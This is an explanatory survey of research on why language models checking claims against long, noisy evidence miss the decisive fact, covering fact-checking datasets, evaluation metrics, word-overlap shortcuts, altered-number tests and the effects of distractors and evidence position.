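# Why language models checking claims against long, noisy evidence miss the decisive fact

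## What does it mean to check a claim against noisy evidence?

Claim verification means deciding whether a body of text supports or contradicts a statement. It is one step in automated fact-checking, which *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 199 papers, divides into four stages: detecting statements that need checking, retrieving evidence, verifying the statements, and writing an explanation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used in all four. One explanation for their failures at verification is that a model matches the gist of the evidence to the gist of the claim, and so misses the one fact in a long passage that settles the matter. This explanation is hard to confirm because several different failures lead to the same wrong answer.

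To check a claim, a verifier, here a language model, reads it alongside the evidence and returns a verdict of supported, refuted or, in many datasets, not enough information. The evidence is a set of passages, typically sentences or paragraphs from a source such as Wikipedia. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as *p* = *f*(*c*, *E*), where *f* is the verifier, *c* the claim, *E* the set of passages and *p* the verdict, which in that paper can only be true or false. Evidence is noisy when much of it is irrelevant to the claim. The decisive fact is the part of the evidence that settles the claim.

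### An invented example

Neither the bridge nor the engineer in this example exists. The claim is: "The Aldermoor Bridge, designed by Ruth Callan, opened in 1987." The evidence is an encyclopedia article of some 800 words, which includes this paragraph:

> The Aldermoor Bridge carries the coast road over the mouth of the Wenn. Ruth Callan designed it with a single concrete tower, which stands nearer the north bank because the rock there is sounder. The ferry company, whose trade collapsed once the bridge opened in 1978, sold its two boats to an operator further up the coast. Callan went on to teach, and her drawings for the tower hang in the county hall.

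Some readers judge a claim by overall semantic fit, meaning how closely the general sense of the article resembles that of the claim. Here, the article has the same bridge and engineer as the claim, it mentions an opening, and its year differs only in the order of two digits. Because nearly everything matches, such a reader wrongly answers "supported".

A more careful reader starts with what must be true for the claim to hold: Callan designed the bridge, and it opened in 1987. She looks for an opening date, finds 1978 in the clause about the ferry company, and answers "refuted" because the years differ. Agreement elsewhere in the article doesn't change her answer, because the claim is false if any part of it is false.

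### The datasets

Four collections of claims recur in research on this problem. The oldest is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, altered many of them and, in a separate pass, labelled each one as supported, refuted or not enough information. The claims are short, and most can be checked against a single sentence, though 16.82% require combining several.

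Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) collected a harder set of 26,171 claims in *HoVer*, each of which needs linked facts from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. They lengthened a claim by replacing a name with a description. For example, "Patrick Carpentier" became the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART racing season, so a verifier has to work out who that was before it can check what he drove.

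*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) added tables to the evidence, so its 87,026 claims are checked against Wikipedia sentences, table cells or both. As in the bridge example, annotators could mark a claim as supported only if the evidence verified every part of it, but could mark it as refuted if the evidence contradicted any one part. About 56% of the claims are supported, 39% are refuted and 5% are undecided.

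*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) takes 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, pairs them with web evidence in the form of questions and answers, and adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. In the test set, 62% of the claims are refuted, because journalists tend to choose false or misleading statements to check. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also object that the refuted claims in datasets such as FEVER and FEVEROUS are corrupted versions of existing sentences. The bridge claim is also a true sentence with one detail changed. A verifier's performance on such claims may not carry over to claims made by politicians and social media users.

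### Gold evidence, retrieved evidence and distractors

A verifier can only use the evidence it is given. Gold evidence is the passages that human annotators marked as settling the claim. It is dependable but incomplete. For 1% of the FEVER data, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia without a time limit, and compared the results with the ordinary annotations. Of the sentences the ordinary annotators had marked, 95.42% were good evidence, but they had found only 72.36% of the sentences that could have served as evidence. Gold evidence can also be noisy. If an annotator marks the paragraph about the Aldermoor Bridge, the evidence includes the rock, the boats and the drawings as well as the date, and even the one sentence that matters is mostly about a ferry company.

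The evidence a search system retrieves may not contain the decisive fact. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), which still uses FEVER and FEVEROUS, the search matches any word of the claim, takes five pages, ranks their sentences and table cells by wording, and keeps at most 100 of them. If a claim depends on one sentence, up to 99 of those items could be irrelevant. Missing evidence is more of a problem for claims that link several facts. When Jiang and colleagues retrieved 100 documents per claim by matching words and word pairs, the documents included every necessary article for 80% of claims that needed two articles, 39% of those that needed three and 15% of those that needed four. In the remaining cases, even careful reading of the documents could not have recovered the full evidence.

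Searching by wording also brings in distractors, which resemble the claim in topic or wording but do not settle it. An article about another of Callan's bridges that did open in 1987 would be a misleading distractor for the bridge claim, because it contains the year the claim gives. HOVER includes similar distractors. To make some of its false claims, Jiang and colleagues replaced a name in the claim with a name of the same type from one of eight distracting documents, so a false claim can share a name with an unrelated document. Decisive evidence may look quite unlike the claim. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which a reader can refute from the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", though Fiji does not appear in it.

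### Abstention and answers without evidence

A verdict of "not enough information" is an abstention, and annotators disagree about when it is correct. For example, the only evidence for checking the claim "Shakira is Canadian" might be a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to abstain in this case, since a person can hold two citizenships. Aly and colleagues used the same example but chose "refuted", because a reader of the evidence would feel misled by the claim. A verifier that always treats such cases the same way would therefore be right on one dataset and wrong on the other.

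The line between "refuted" and "not enough information" is even harder to draw when a claim links several facts. Jiang and colleagues found that when another annotator relabelled a sample of 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority. When they merged the two classes into one, "not supported", agreement rose to 90%. But merging them also makes it harder to tell why a verifier failed. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reduces HOVER, FEVEROUS and a third dataset to two verdicts, supports and refutes. With only those options, a model that overlooked the clause about the ferry company has to guess, and a correct guess can't be distinguished from a verdict based on the clause.

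A model may also reach a correct verdict without using the evidence, because the wording of a claim can hint at its label or because the model met the fact in training. Researchers check for this with a claim-only baseline, the score of a verifier that sees only the claim. On HOVER, where half of the development claims are supported, the model that Jiang and colleagues trained reached 63.7% accuracy with no evidence, 73.7% with retrieved evidence and 81.2% with all the gold evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 53.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o without evidence on the development portion of AVeriTeC, which is below the 61% that answering "refuted" every time would score. For systems that do search, AVeriTeC provides roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, which gives an idea of how much irrelevant text real fact-checking can involve.

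### Measuring length

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so the 800-word article on the bridge is roughly 1,100 tokens. Context length is the number of tokens a model is given at once, including the instructions, the claim and the evidence. The context window is the maximum context length, which for the current Claude models is one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, according to Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows*. The article on the bridge would fill about a thousandth of that, so lack of space doesn't explain why a model misses the date. However, the same documentation warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

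### Measuring success

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Accuracy overstates the performance of a verifier that favours the most common verdict, so many papers report macro-F1 instead. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all verdict classes. The F1 score for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the verifier's answers in that class that are correct, and recall is the share of claims truly in that class that the verifier identifies.

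Suppose the evidence supports 80 of 100 claims and refutes the other 20. One verifier answers "supported" every time, as a reader judging by overall semantic fit might do if every false claim were as nearly true as the one about the bridge. Another checks details imperfectly, catching 10 of the 20 false claims and wrongly rejecting 5 of the 80 true ones.

| | Always answers "supported" | Looks at details |
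|---|---|---|
| Supported: precision, recall, F1 | 0.80, 1.00, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.94, 0.91 |
| Refuted: precision, recall, F1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Accuracy separates the two verifiers by five points and macro-F1 by thirty. (Papers usually multiply macro-F1 by 100, so that 0.74 becomes 74.)

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes some quirks of macro-F1. Some papers use the same name for a different formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The two formulas give almost the same result for the verifier that looks at details, 0.740 and 0.746, but they can differ by as much as 0.5 in extreme cases. Macro-F1 also does not treat all classes strictly equally, because the precision for one class depends on how common the others are. If the same verifier, with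 the same error rates for each class, checked 80 false claims instead of 20, its macro-F1 would fall from 0.74 to 0.70. Scores from datasets with different mixtures of verdicts are therefore not directly comparable.

### The explanation and its two parts

In July 2024 Gong and colleagues attributed the poor results they saw when a language model is simply given all the evidence and asked whether a claim is true to noise in both the evidence and the claim. In the evidence, the key information is a small part of a passage and lies deep inside irrelevant text. The claim combines several aspects in one convoluted statement, which causes trouble because language models "tend to compare the overall semantic meaning rather than scrutinize minor details". A claim with one small error should count as false even if the rest fits the evidence, so a verifier with this tendency would catch only the obvious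 errors.

Gong and colleagues assert this tendency without citing a study for it, and none of their experiments isolates it. They measured the macro-F1 of a system that summarises the evidence around keywords from the claim and also splits the claim into parts, then measured it again with components removed. They tested it on HOVER and the text-only part of FEVEROUS, using two open models, Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, that are old by the standards of late 2026. They used only gold evidence, which is a strength of the design because it largely rules out failed retrieval as the cause of the errors. But they did not compare claims that are wrong in one detail with claims that are wrong throughout, or lengthen a passage while keeping its decisive fact the same. The system's better scores fit their explanation, but might also appear if splitting a claim merely made the system more likely to answer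 "false".

The explanation combines two failures that could occur separately. The verifier may judge by resemblance, basing its answer on the general agreement between the claim and the evidence even though it has the date available. Or it may fail to locate the fact, so that the clause about the ferry company doesn't affect its answer, even though it would compare the years correctly.

Shortening the article in the bridge example to one sentence, "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1978," would help distinguish the two problems. A verifier that only had trouble locating the date should now answer correctly. One that judges by resemblance may still answer "supported", because the sentence differs from the claim in little more than the order of two digits and so resembles it at least as closely as the full article did. Filtering the evidence would help with the first problem but might not help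 with the second.

With the full article in place, the two are much harder to distinguish. A verifier that has missed the date has little to go on except the general resemblance, so it may well answer "supported". It might also abstain, if the test allows it to. True claims don't help distinguish them either. If the claim had given the year as 1978, a verifier that judges by resemblance would have answered "supported" and been marked correct without comparing the dates.

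## Do models judge by resemblance instead of by the decisive detail?

Short texts are the most direct way to test whether models judge by resemblance, because a verifier can hardly miss a fact in a single sentence. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2019, though most of these tests measure shared words, which are only one kind of resemblance.

### Word overlap

The early tests used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). This is a simple form of claim verification, with the premise as the evidence and the hypothesis as the claim. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested whether models had learned to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the thousands of sentence pairs they generated.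 For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same.

The four models they tested did well on an ordinary test of the task. On the new pairs, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 0% on pairs that swapped the two parties, as with the doctors and the lawyer. The models may have learned this shortcut from their training data, where 2,158 examples agreed with it and only 261 contradicted it.

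*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar error in verifying claims from conversations, where the evidence is usually only a sentence or two. One speaker describes biathlon as two sports combined in an event "called the cross country ski race", while the evidence describes it as cross-country skiing and rifle shooting. Three of six models answered "supported". Models tended to make this error when the claim and the evidence shared many words, though the paper doesn't give a count. Another example shows the opposite error. A speaker correctly says that the musician Dave Grohl belonged to the band Them Crooked Vultures, and adds that it was not one of his best groups. Four of the six models answered "refuted", apparently because of the negative phrase, even though the evidence names both the musician and the band.

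Larger models rely less on shared words. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) repeated the word-overlap part of the 2019 test. On pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the smaller version of BERT scored 3.6% after one pass through the training data, while the larger version of a newer model, RoBERTa, scored 92.4% after six passes. On the ordinary test they scored 83.8% and 89.3%, so a standard benchmark would have shown little of the improvement. Size didn't help as much with recognising paraphrases. The best model scored only 42.0% on pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which share their words but differ in meaning.

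Shared words could still mislead later chatbots, at least in arithmetic. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) added an irrelevant sentence to school-level word problems. For example, a question about how many apples Judy had might come with a sentence about Judy's mother. GPT-4 used the irrelevant sentence in 35.5% of problems when the sentence shared a name with the question, and in 21.1% when it did not. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 67.1% and 35.5%. On simpler artificial problems, GPT-4 almost never used the irrelevant sentence. These errors concern which sentence a model picks out, so they are better evidence of how models find the decisive fact than of how they judge it.

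### Shared words and shared meaning

Gong and colleagues, who proposed the explanation, wrote that models compare overall meaning. Word overlap is a poor measure of that, because two sentences can have similar meanings while sharing few words. Suppose the evidence is "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1978" and the claim is "Traffic first crossed Callan's span over the Wenn in 1987". A verifier that counts shared words has little reason to accept the claim, but one that compares overall meaning might accept it, because only the year is wrong. The sentences about the doctors and the lawyer can't show which comparison a model is making, since they share both their words and their gist.

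Relying on wording can also make a verifier reject true claims. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, the claim "Water boils at 100C" is checked against a document that gives the boiling point as 212F. MiniCheck-7B, a model trained specifically to check claims, answered that the document did not support the claim, even though the two temperatures are the same.

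### The errors of a small verifier

Rao and Callison-Burch also studied what kinds of reasoning the usual datasets require. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines several datasets of claims and documents. They kept the 24,100 where its verdict matched the label. Most of the reasoning consisted of finding a passage that directly stated or contradicted the claim. In one example, the claim copied a sentence in the document word for word. A verifier that judges by resemblance could do well on many such examples.

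They then trained a verifier with one billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) on this reasoning and sorted its errors by type. On the general claims of LLM-AggreFact, the most common error, at 5.3% of all examples, was lexical overlap bias, which means accepting a claim because its wording resembles the document's. Failure to combine information from several sentences came next, at 4.6%.

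On scientific claims, the verifier's most common type of error was overcaution, at 41.4% of errors. It rejected claims unless the document explicitly stated every part of them. For example, it rejected a true claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. The 41.4% can't be compared with the 5.3%, which is a share of all examples. But the same verifier accepted one kind of claim too readily and rejected another too readily, so a general tendency to accept whatever looks similar can't explain all its errors.

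The error types also depend partly on interpretation. In one case, the verifier wrongly accepted a claim that the football manager Roberto Martinez felt Seamus Coleman should have had a free kick before conceding a penalty. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the error to matching phrases, but they did not reword the claim to see whether the verdict changed. They also caution that a larger model might make different errors.

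### Errors in the labels

Some apparent errors are correct verdicts that disagree with a faulty label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) had four large models check 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. At least one model disagreed with the label in about 40% of the examples. Three model judges then assessed the reasoning behind these disagreements and found no fault with it in 344 cases. Human annotators reviewed those cases and concluded that the label was wrong in 117, the case was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68.

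One of the ambiguous cases depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" referred to the same football club. Both are names for Manchester United, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have labelled the claim unsupported.

The judges set aside about half of the models' disagreements with the labels because the reasoning looked faulty. Many of those were probably real errors, so we can't conclude that models are usually right when they disagree with a label. For the question of resemblance, it matters more which labels changed. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, the number of unsupported claims fell from 869 to 693, while the number of supported claims rose from 872 to 897. The original labels had therefore made many defensible "supported" verdicts look like errors. Unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 in one set of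 news summaries, and from 150 to 133 in HOVER, one of the two datasets that Gong and colleagues used.

The annotators found wrong labels in 6.7% of the whole sample, more than the 5.3% of examples that Rao and Callison-Burch attribute to lexical overlap. The two studies share much of their data, so some of those overlap errors could also be wrong labels.

### Near misses

*SIN-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing similarity of meaning. In one of its tasks, a model receives a scientific paper, a question about it, an answer, and figures and passages offered as evidence for the answer, and must decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The benchmark includes 24 cases with plainly irrelevant evidence and 24 near misses, in which the evidence is related to the question but is ambiguous or does not fully support the answer.

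Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B rejected all of the irrelevant evidence. On the near misses, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rejecting 10 of the 24 for a score of 0.417. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.250, GPT-5 0.208 and Qwen3-VL-8B 0.044. A coin toss would have scored about 0.5. All of these models could tell whether evidence was on the right topic, but they usually accepted any that was.

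This is what one would expect of models that judge by overall semantic fit, but the test has several weaknesses as evidence for that:

- The answer was correct in every near miss. A model may have accepted the evidence because it agreed with the answer, whether from the rest of the paper or from memory.
- The near misses are cases in which a panel of three models failed to agree that the evidence was good enough. The panels came from a pool that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, so the correct verdict is itself open to doubt.
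- The inputs average about 18,000 tokens, so a model could also have gone wrong because of their length.
- With only 24 cases, a single verdict changes the score by four percentage points.

### Altered numbers

The claim about the Aldermoor Bridge is false because of one wrong number. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) made many claims like this by taking real numerical claims from QuanTemp, a fact-checking dataset, and altering the numbers in six ways while leaving the gold evidence unchanged. One claim gives the US unemployment rate in February 2020 as 3.5%. When they changed this to "six percent", a model still answered "true", although the evidence gives the correct figure.

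The table shows how often models gave the correct verdict on true claims and on the same claims altered to make them false. The last two columns are for versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, that Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned on this task.

| Alteration | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B tuned on unaltered claims | Qwen3-8B tuned on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (claim is true) | 78.1% | 86.4% | 95.8% | 93.2% |
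| "3.5%" to "thirty-five percent" | 86.1% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 96.3% |
| "50 years" to "about 5 years" | 92.7% | 85.1% | 8.6% | 95.7% |
| "30 million" to "10–15 million" | 93.4% | 82.4% | 9.5% | 95.8% |
| "12 points" to "47 points" | 90.1% | 87.0% | 12.5% | 99.5% |
| "5%" to "-5%" | 39.2% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| "3.5%" to "####" | 17.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Average over altered claims | 74.0% | 62.8% | 8.7% | 97.7% |

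GPT-5.4 Pro's average of 74.0% understates how well it notices wrong numbers, because the average includes claims in which "####" replaces the number. Aarnes and Setty count these as false, but a model could reasonably treat the number as missing and judge the rest of the claim. Without these claims, the average would be about 87%. Missing a minus sign is harder to excuse because the sign reverses the meaning, and GPT-5.4 Pro missed it more than half the time. But there were only 52 such claims, and the model might have read the sign as a stray dash.

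On the other four alterations, GPT-5.4 Pro scored between 86% and 93%, higher than its score on the true claims, so it was more likely to reject a true claim than to accept one with an ordinary wrong number. The untuned models don't seem to depend on matching the number's written form either. When Aarnes and Setty rewrote numbers in words or digits without changing their value, GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 81.4% of the true claims, compared with 78.1% in their original form.

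Some evidence suggests that resemblance matters. Qwen3-8B correctly judged 88.0% of altered claims when the new number was within 10% of the original, and 96.7% when it differed by more than 100%. A close number makes the claim more like the evidence, but it is also harder to compare, especially if the claim is approximate.

The QuanTemp evidence has a median length of 535 words, so a model could have missed the number. Aarnes and Setty largely removed this problem in another test, which used the VitaminC dataset. It pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. They selected 5,227 pairs in which one version supports the claim and the other refutes it because of a different number. The evidence has a median length of 26 words, so this test is close to cutting the bridge article down to one sentence. A verifier that judged only by resemblance would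 tend to give both versions the same verdict and get one wrong.

The untuned Qwen3-8B got both versions right in 84.3% of pairs. It wrongly accepted the claim in 8.4% of pairs and wrongly rejected it in 8.8%. These figures overstate its misjudgements, because about two-thirds of its errors on individual examples were answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. So when the decisive fact is in plain view, even a fairly small model usually notices that a number is wrong. Qwen3-8B wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before each verdict, which may have helped.

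### Training models to notice wrong numbers

The third column of results in the table shows that training can create the problem. After fine-tuning on unaltered claims, Qwen3-8B accepted almost all true claims, but it also accepted more than 90% of the altered ones. Aarnes and Setty argue that it learned to confirm claims that looked right because its training data included no plausible claims whose numbers conflicted with the evidence. Similarly, the training data for the models in the 2019 test included few examples that contradicted their shortcut.

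The remedy was adversarial fine-tuning, which here means including altered claims in the training data. Qwen3-8B's average on the altered test claims rose to 97.7% after training on equal numbers of altered and unaltered claims, and to 98.7% after training on altered claims alone. Even a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 88.4%, well above GPT-5.4 Pro. The improvement over the untuned model was greatest when the altered number was within 25% of the original. This suggests the tuned model had learned to compare the numbers, because a model that merely recognised tampered text should have improved most on the obvious changes.

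However, the model learned only a narrow skill. A version trained without "####" claims got only 13.4% of them right. On the VitaminC pairs, the model tuned on both kinds of QuanTemp claim did much worse than the untuned one, getting both versions right in 54.5% of pairs. It wrongly accepted the claim in 31.5% of pairs and wrongly rejected it in 15.0%. For example, it took "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which works on QuanTemp but fails when a claim sets a limit.

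A prompt that described this mistake raised the share of fully correct pairs to 69.2%, while a prompt asking for step-by-step comparison lowered it to 46.2%. The tuned model's response to the second prompt contained only a verdict, without the requested steps. Training on both datasets worked much better, with 97.2% of VitaminC pairs fully correct and 98.2% accuracy on QuanTemp.

Results on other data were mixed. On Spanish claims made false by an alteration, tuning on QuanTemp raised accuracy from 73.7% to 97.1%, but the untuned model had given a readable verdict on only 175 of the 717 claims. On the numerical claims in AVeriTeC, the tuned and untuned models did not differ significantly in accuracy when both gave a readable verdict. Aarnes and Setty trained and tested each version only once, and always with gold evidence, so it isn't clear how well the remedy would work with noisy search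 results.

### Do errors lean towards "supported"?

If models judged mainly by resemblance, they should accept false claims more often than they reject true ones. Aarnes and Setty's results allow this comparison for several models. The QuanTemp rows below cover unaltered claims and leave out unreadable answers.

| Test and model | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.7% | 21.9% |
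| QuanTemp, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| QuanTemp, Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| VitaminC, Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| VitaminC, Qwen3-8B tuned on QuanTemp | 31.5% | 15.0% |

The untuned models lean towards rejecting claims on QuanTemp but lean neither way on VitaminC. They could answer only "true" or "false", so they may have rejected some claims on which they would otherwise have abstained. The unaltered false claims on QuanTemp may also be wrong in more than one detail, which would make them easier to reject than a claim like the one about the bridge.

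The models of 2019 leaned towards "supported", as did Qwen3-8B after one-sided training and models judging claims with an added minus sign. The lean also appears in the near misses of *SIN-Bench*, where recent models accepted most of the evidence, but those cases have no matching set of true ones to show how often the same models reject good evidence. Tests with matched true and false claims, such as those about novels, measure a lean better.

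The tests of recent large models cover altered numbers and near-miss evidence from scientific papers. The tests of swapped roles used much older models, and none of the tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. None systematically changes a single name, place or date in a claim while keeping the evidence to a sentence or two.

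## How much accuracy is lost when the decisive fact sits in a long text?

One way to measure how much accuracy a model loses on long texts is to take evidence it can already use, surround it with text unrelated to the claim, and count how many more verdicts are wrong. In the main experiment of this kind, accuracy fell by 0 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, the dataset and the position of the evidence.

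### Gold evidence inside an article about llamas

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tested five open models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 4,000 claims from HOVER, 4,000 from FEVEROUS and 907 from ClimateFEVER, a collection of real claims about the climate. The researchers joined all the gold evidence for each claim into one block and inserted it into text from Wikipedia's article on the llama. They tried 11 evenly spaced positions, from the beginning to the end, at total lengths of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. For comparison, each model also judged the claims with the evidence alone and with no evidence.

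The table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS. The ranges run from the worst of the four lengths to the best.

| Model | No evidence | Evidence alone | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 |
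| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 |

With the evidence alone, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had an accuracy of 0.82. With the evidence in the middle of the llama article, Qwen3-32B never fell below 0.76, but Qwen2.5-7B fell as low as 0.52. That is close to random guessing, because the sample had roughly equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. It is also lower than the 0.62 Qwen2.5-7B scored with no evidence. If the model had merely missed the evidence and answered from memory, its accuracy should have stayed near 0.62, so the long text must also have lowered its accuracy in some other way.

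Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or the end. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.80 with the evidence at the very beginning, but between 0.57 and 0.72 with it a tenth of the way in. Qwen2.5-7B recovered to between 0.67 and 0.76 when the evidence was at the very end. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, had its lowest score, 0.70, when the evidence came last.

The effect of length was less regular. Averaged over all positions, accuracy was usually lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, but both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered. With the evidence in the middle, Qwen3-32B scored highest at 16,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that the dip at 4,000 might come from how the models were trained at particular lengths, but they did not test this.

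Larger models did better within the same family, as the two Llama models show, but size doesn't explain every difference. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B, yet its lowest score at any position was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the Llama model.

The other two datasets gave very different results. On HOVER, whose claims link several facts, the models scored only 0.61 to 0.65 even with the evidence alone, so they had little accuracy to lose. They had much more to lose on ClimateFEVER, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with the evidence alone and 0.79 with no evidence, but fell as low as 0.33 when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through the text. Qwen2.5-7B also fell to 0.33, while Qwen3-32B stayed at 0.70 or above. A score of 0.33 is too low to come from guessing, so the two smaller models must have favoured the rarer verdict or given many answers that counted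 as wrong for another reason, such as their format.

Because the filler was a single article on an unrelated animal, this experiment isolates the effects of length and position. It provides little evidence about confusing material, since nothing in an article on llamas is likely to pass for evidence about a politician or a film. The researchers also moved the gold evidence as one block, so they did not test the kind of noise Gong and colleagues had in mind, in which the decisive fact is buried deeper within its own paragraph.

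### Unrelated text and look-alikes

Adding a small amount of unrelated text lowers accuracy less. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) gave models either a gold passage alone or the same passage mixed with nine random Wikipedia passages, each about 100 words long. The random passages lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) from 94.4% to 91.5% on FEVER. Its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.5% on FM2, a harder set of claims from a game in which players try to fool each other. FLAN-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, lost only 0.7 points on FEVER and 1.5 on FM2.

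Random passages lowered accuracy far more when the gold passage was missing. ChatGPT scored 82.0% on FEVER with no evidence, but 61.5% with ten random passages. It had no option to abstain, so it may have answered "false" when it found no support. A model that fails to find the evidence in a long text could do the same, which would explain how it can do worse than with no evidence.

Guan and colleagues also tried passages from a search system, which tend to resemble the claim. With ten of these, ChatGPT scored 92.8% on FEVER and 79.1% on FM2, down from 88.5% on FM2 with the gold passage alone. The drop doesn't show how much harm came from passages that only resembled the claim, because the search may also have missed the decisive passage.

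Two papers from 2026 compare the effects of adding related and unrelated text when the necessary information is still available, though they test question answering and other tasks, not claim checking. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 11 existing benchmarks, adding either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with nothing added, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a distractor. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0%, 74.0% and 64.3% under the same conditions.

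On another set of multi-step questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 41.0% with a random document but only to 63.3% with a look-alike. Across all 11 benchmarks, however, look-alikes caused the largest average drop for every model.

The largest drop the paper reports, 80%, is a relative drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models. Lee and colleagues averaged the 11 scores with the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest one. This model's score on a test of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and that alone pulled the average down sharply. With an ordinary average, its score would have fallen from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 45%.

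Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *MUDDLE*. They took 270 questions, each about one long document, and added two or four related or unrelated documents. They found the related documents by searching for the same topic and checked that none contained the answer. The unrelated documents were related distractors for other questions, so the two kinds were similar in origin and length.

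| Added documents | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two unrelated | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Two related | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Four unrelated | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Four related | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Adding four related documents more than tripled the typical length of the text, from roughly 29,000 tokens to 96,000, but lowered no model's accuracy by more than 6.2 points. Related documents reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than unrelated ones did, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the two comparisons, but they ran each test only once. The related documents were also typically 6% to 11% longer, so length may account for part of the small difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash was slightly more accurate with four related documents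 than with four unrelated ones.

It is hard to say why the two papers' results differ so much, because they used different models and tasks. One likely reason is the type of distractor. A passage written to resemble a question may mislead a model more than a real report on the same subject does. If so, *MUDDLE* is a better guide to the accuracy loss with ordinary search results, and *Lost in the Noise* is a better guide to the loss with text that closely imitates the evidence.

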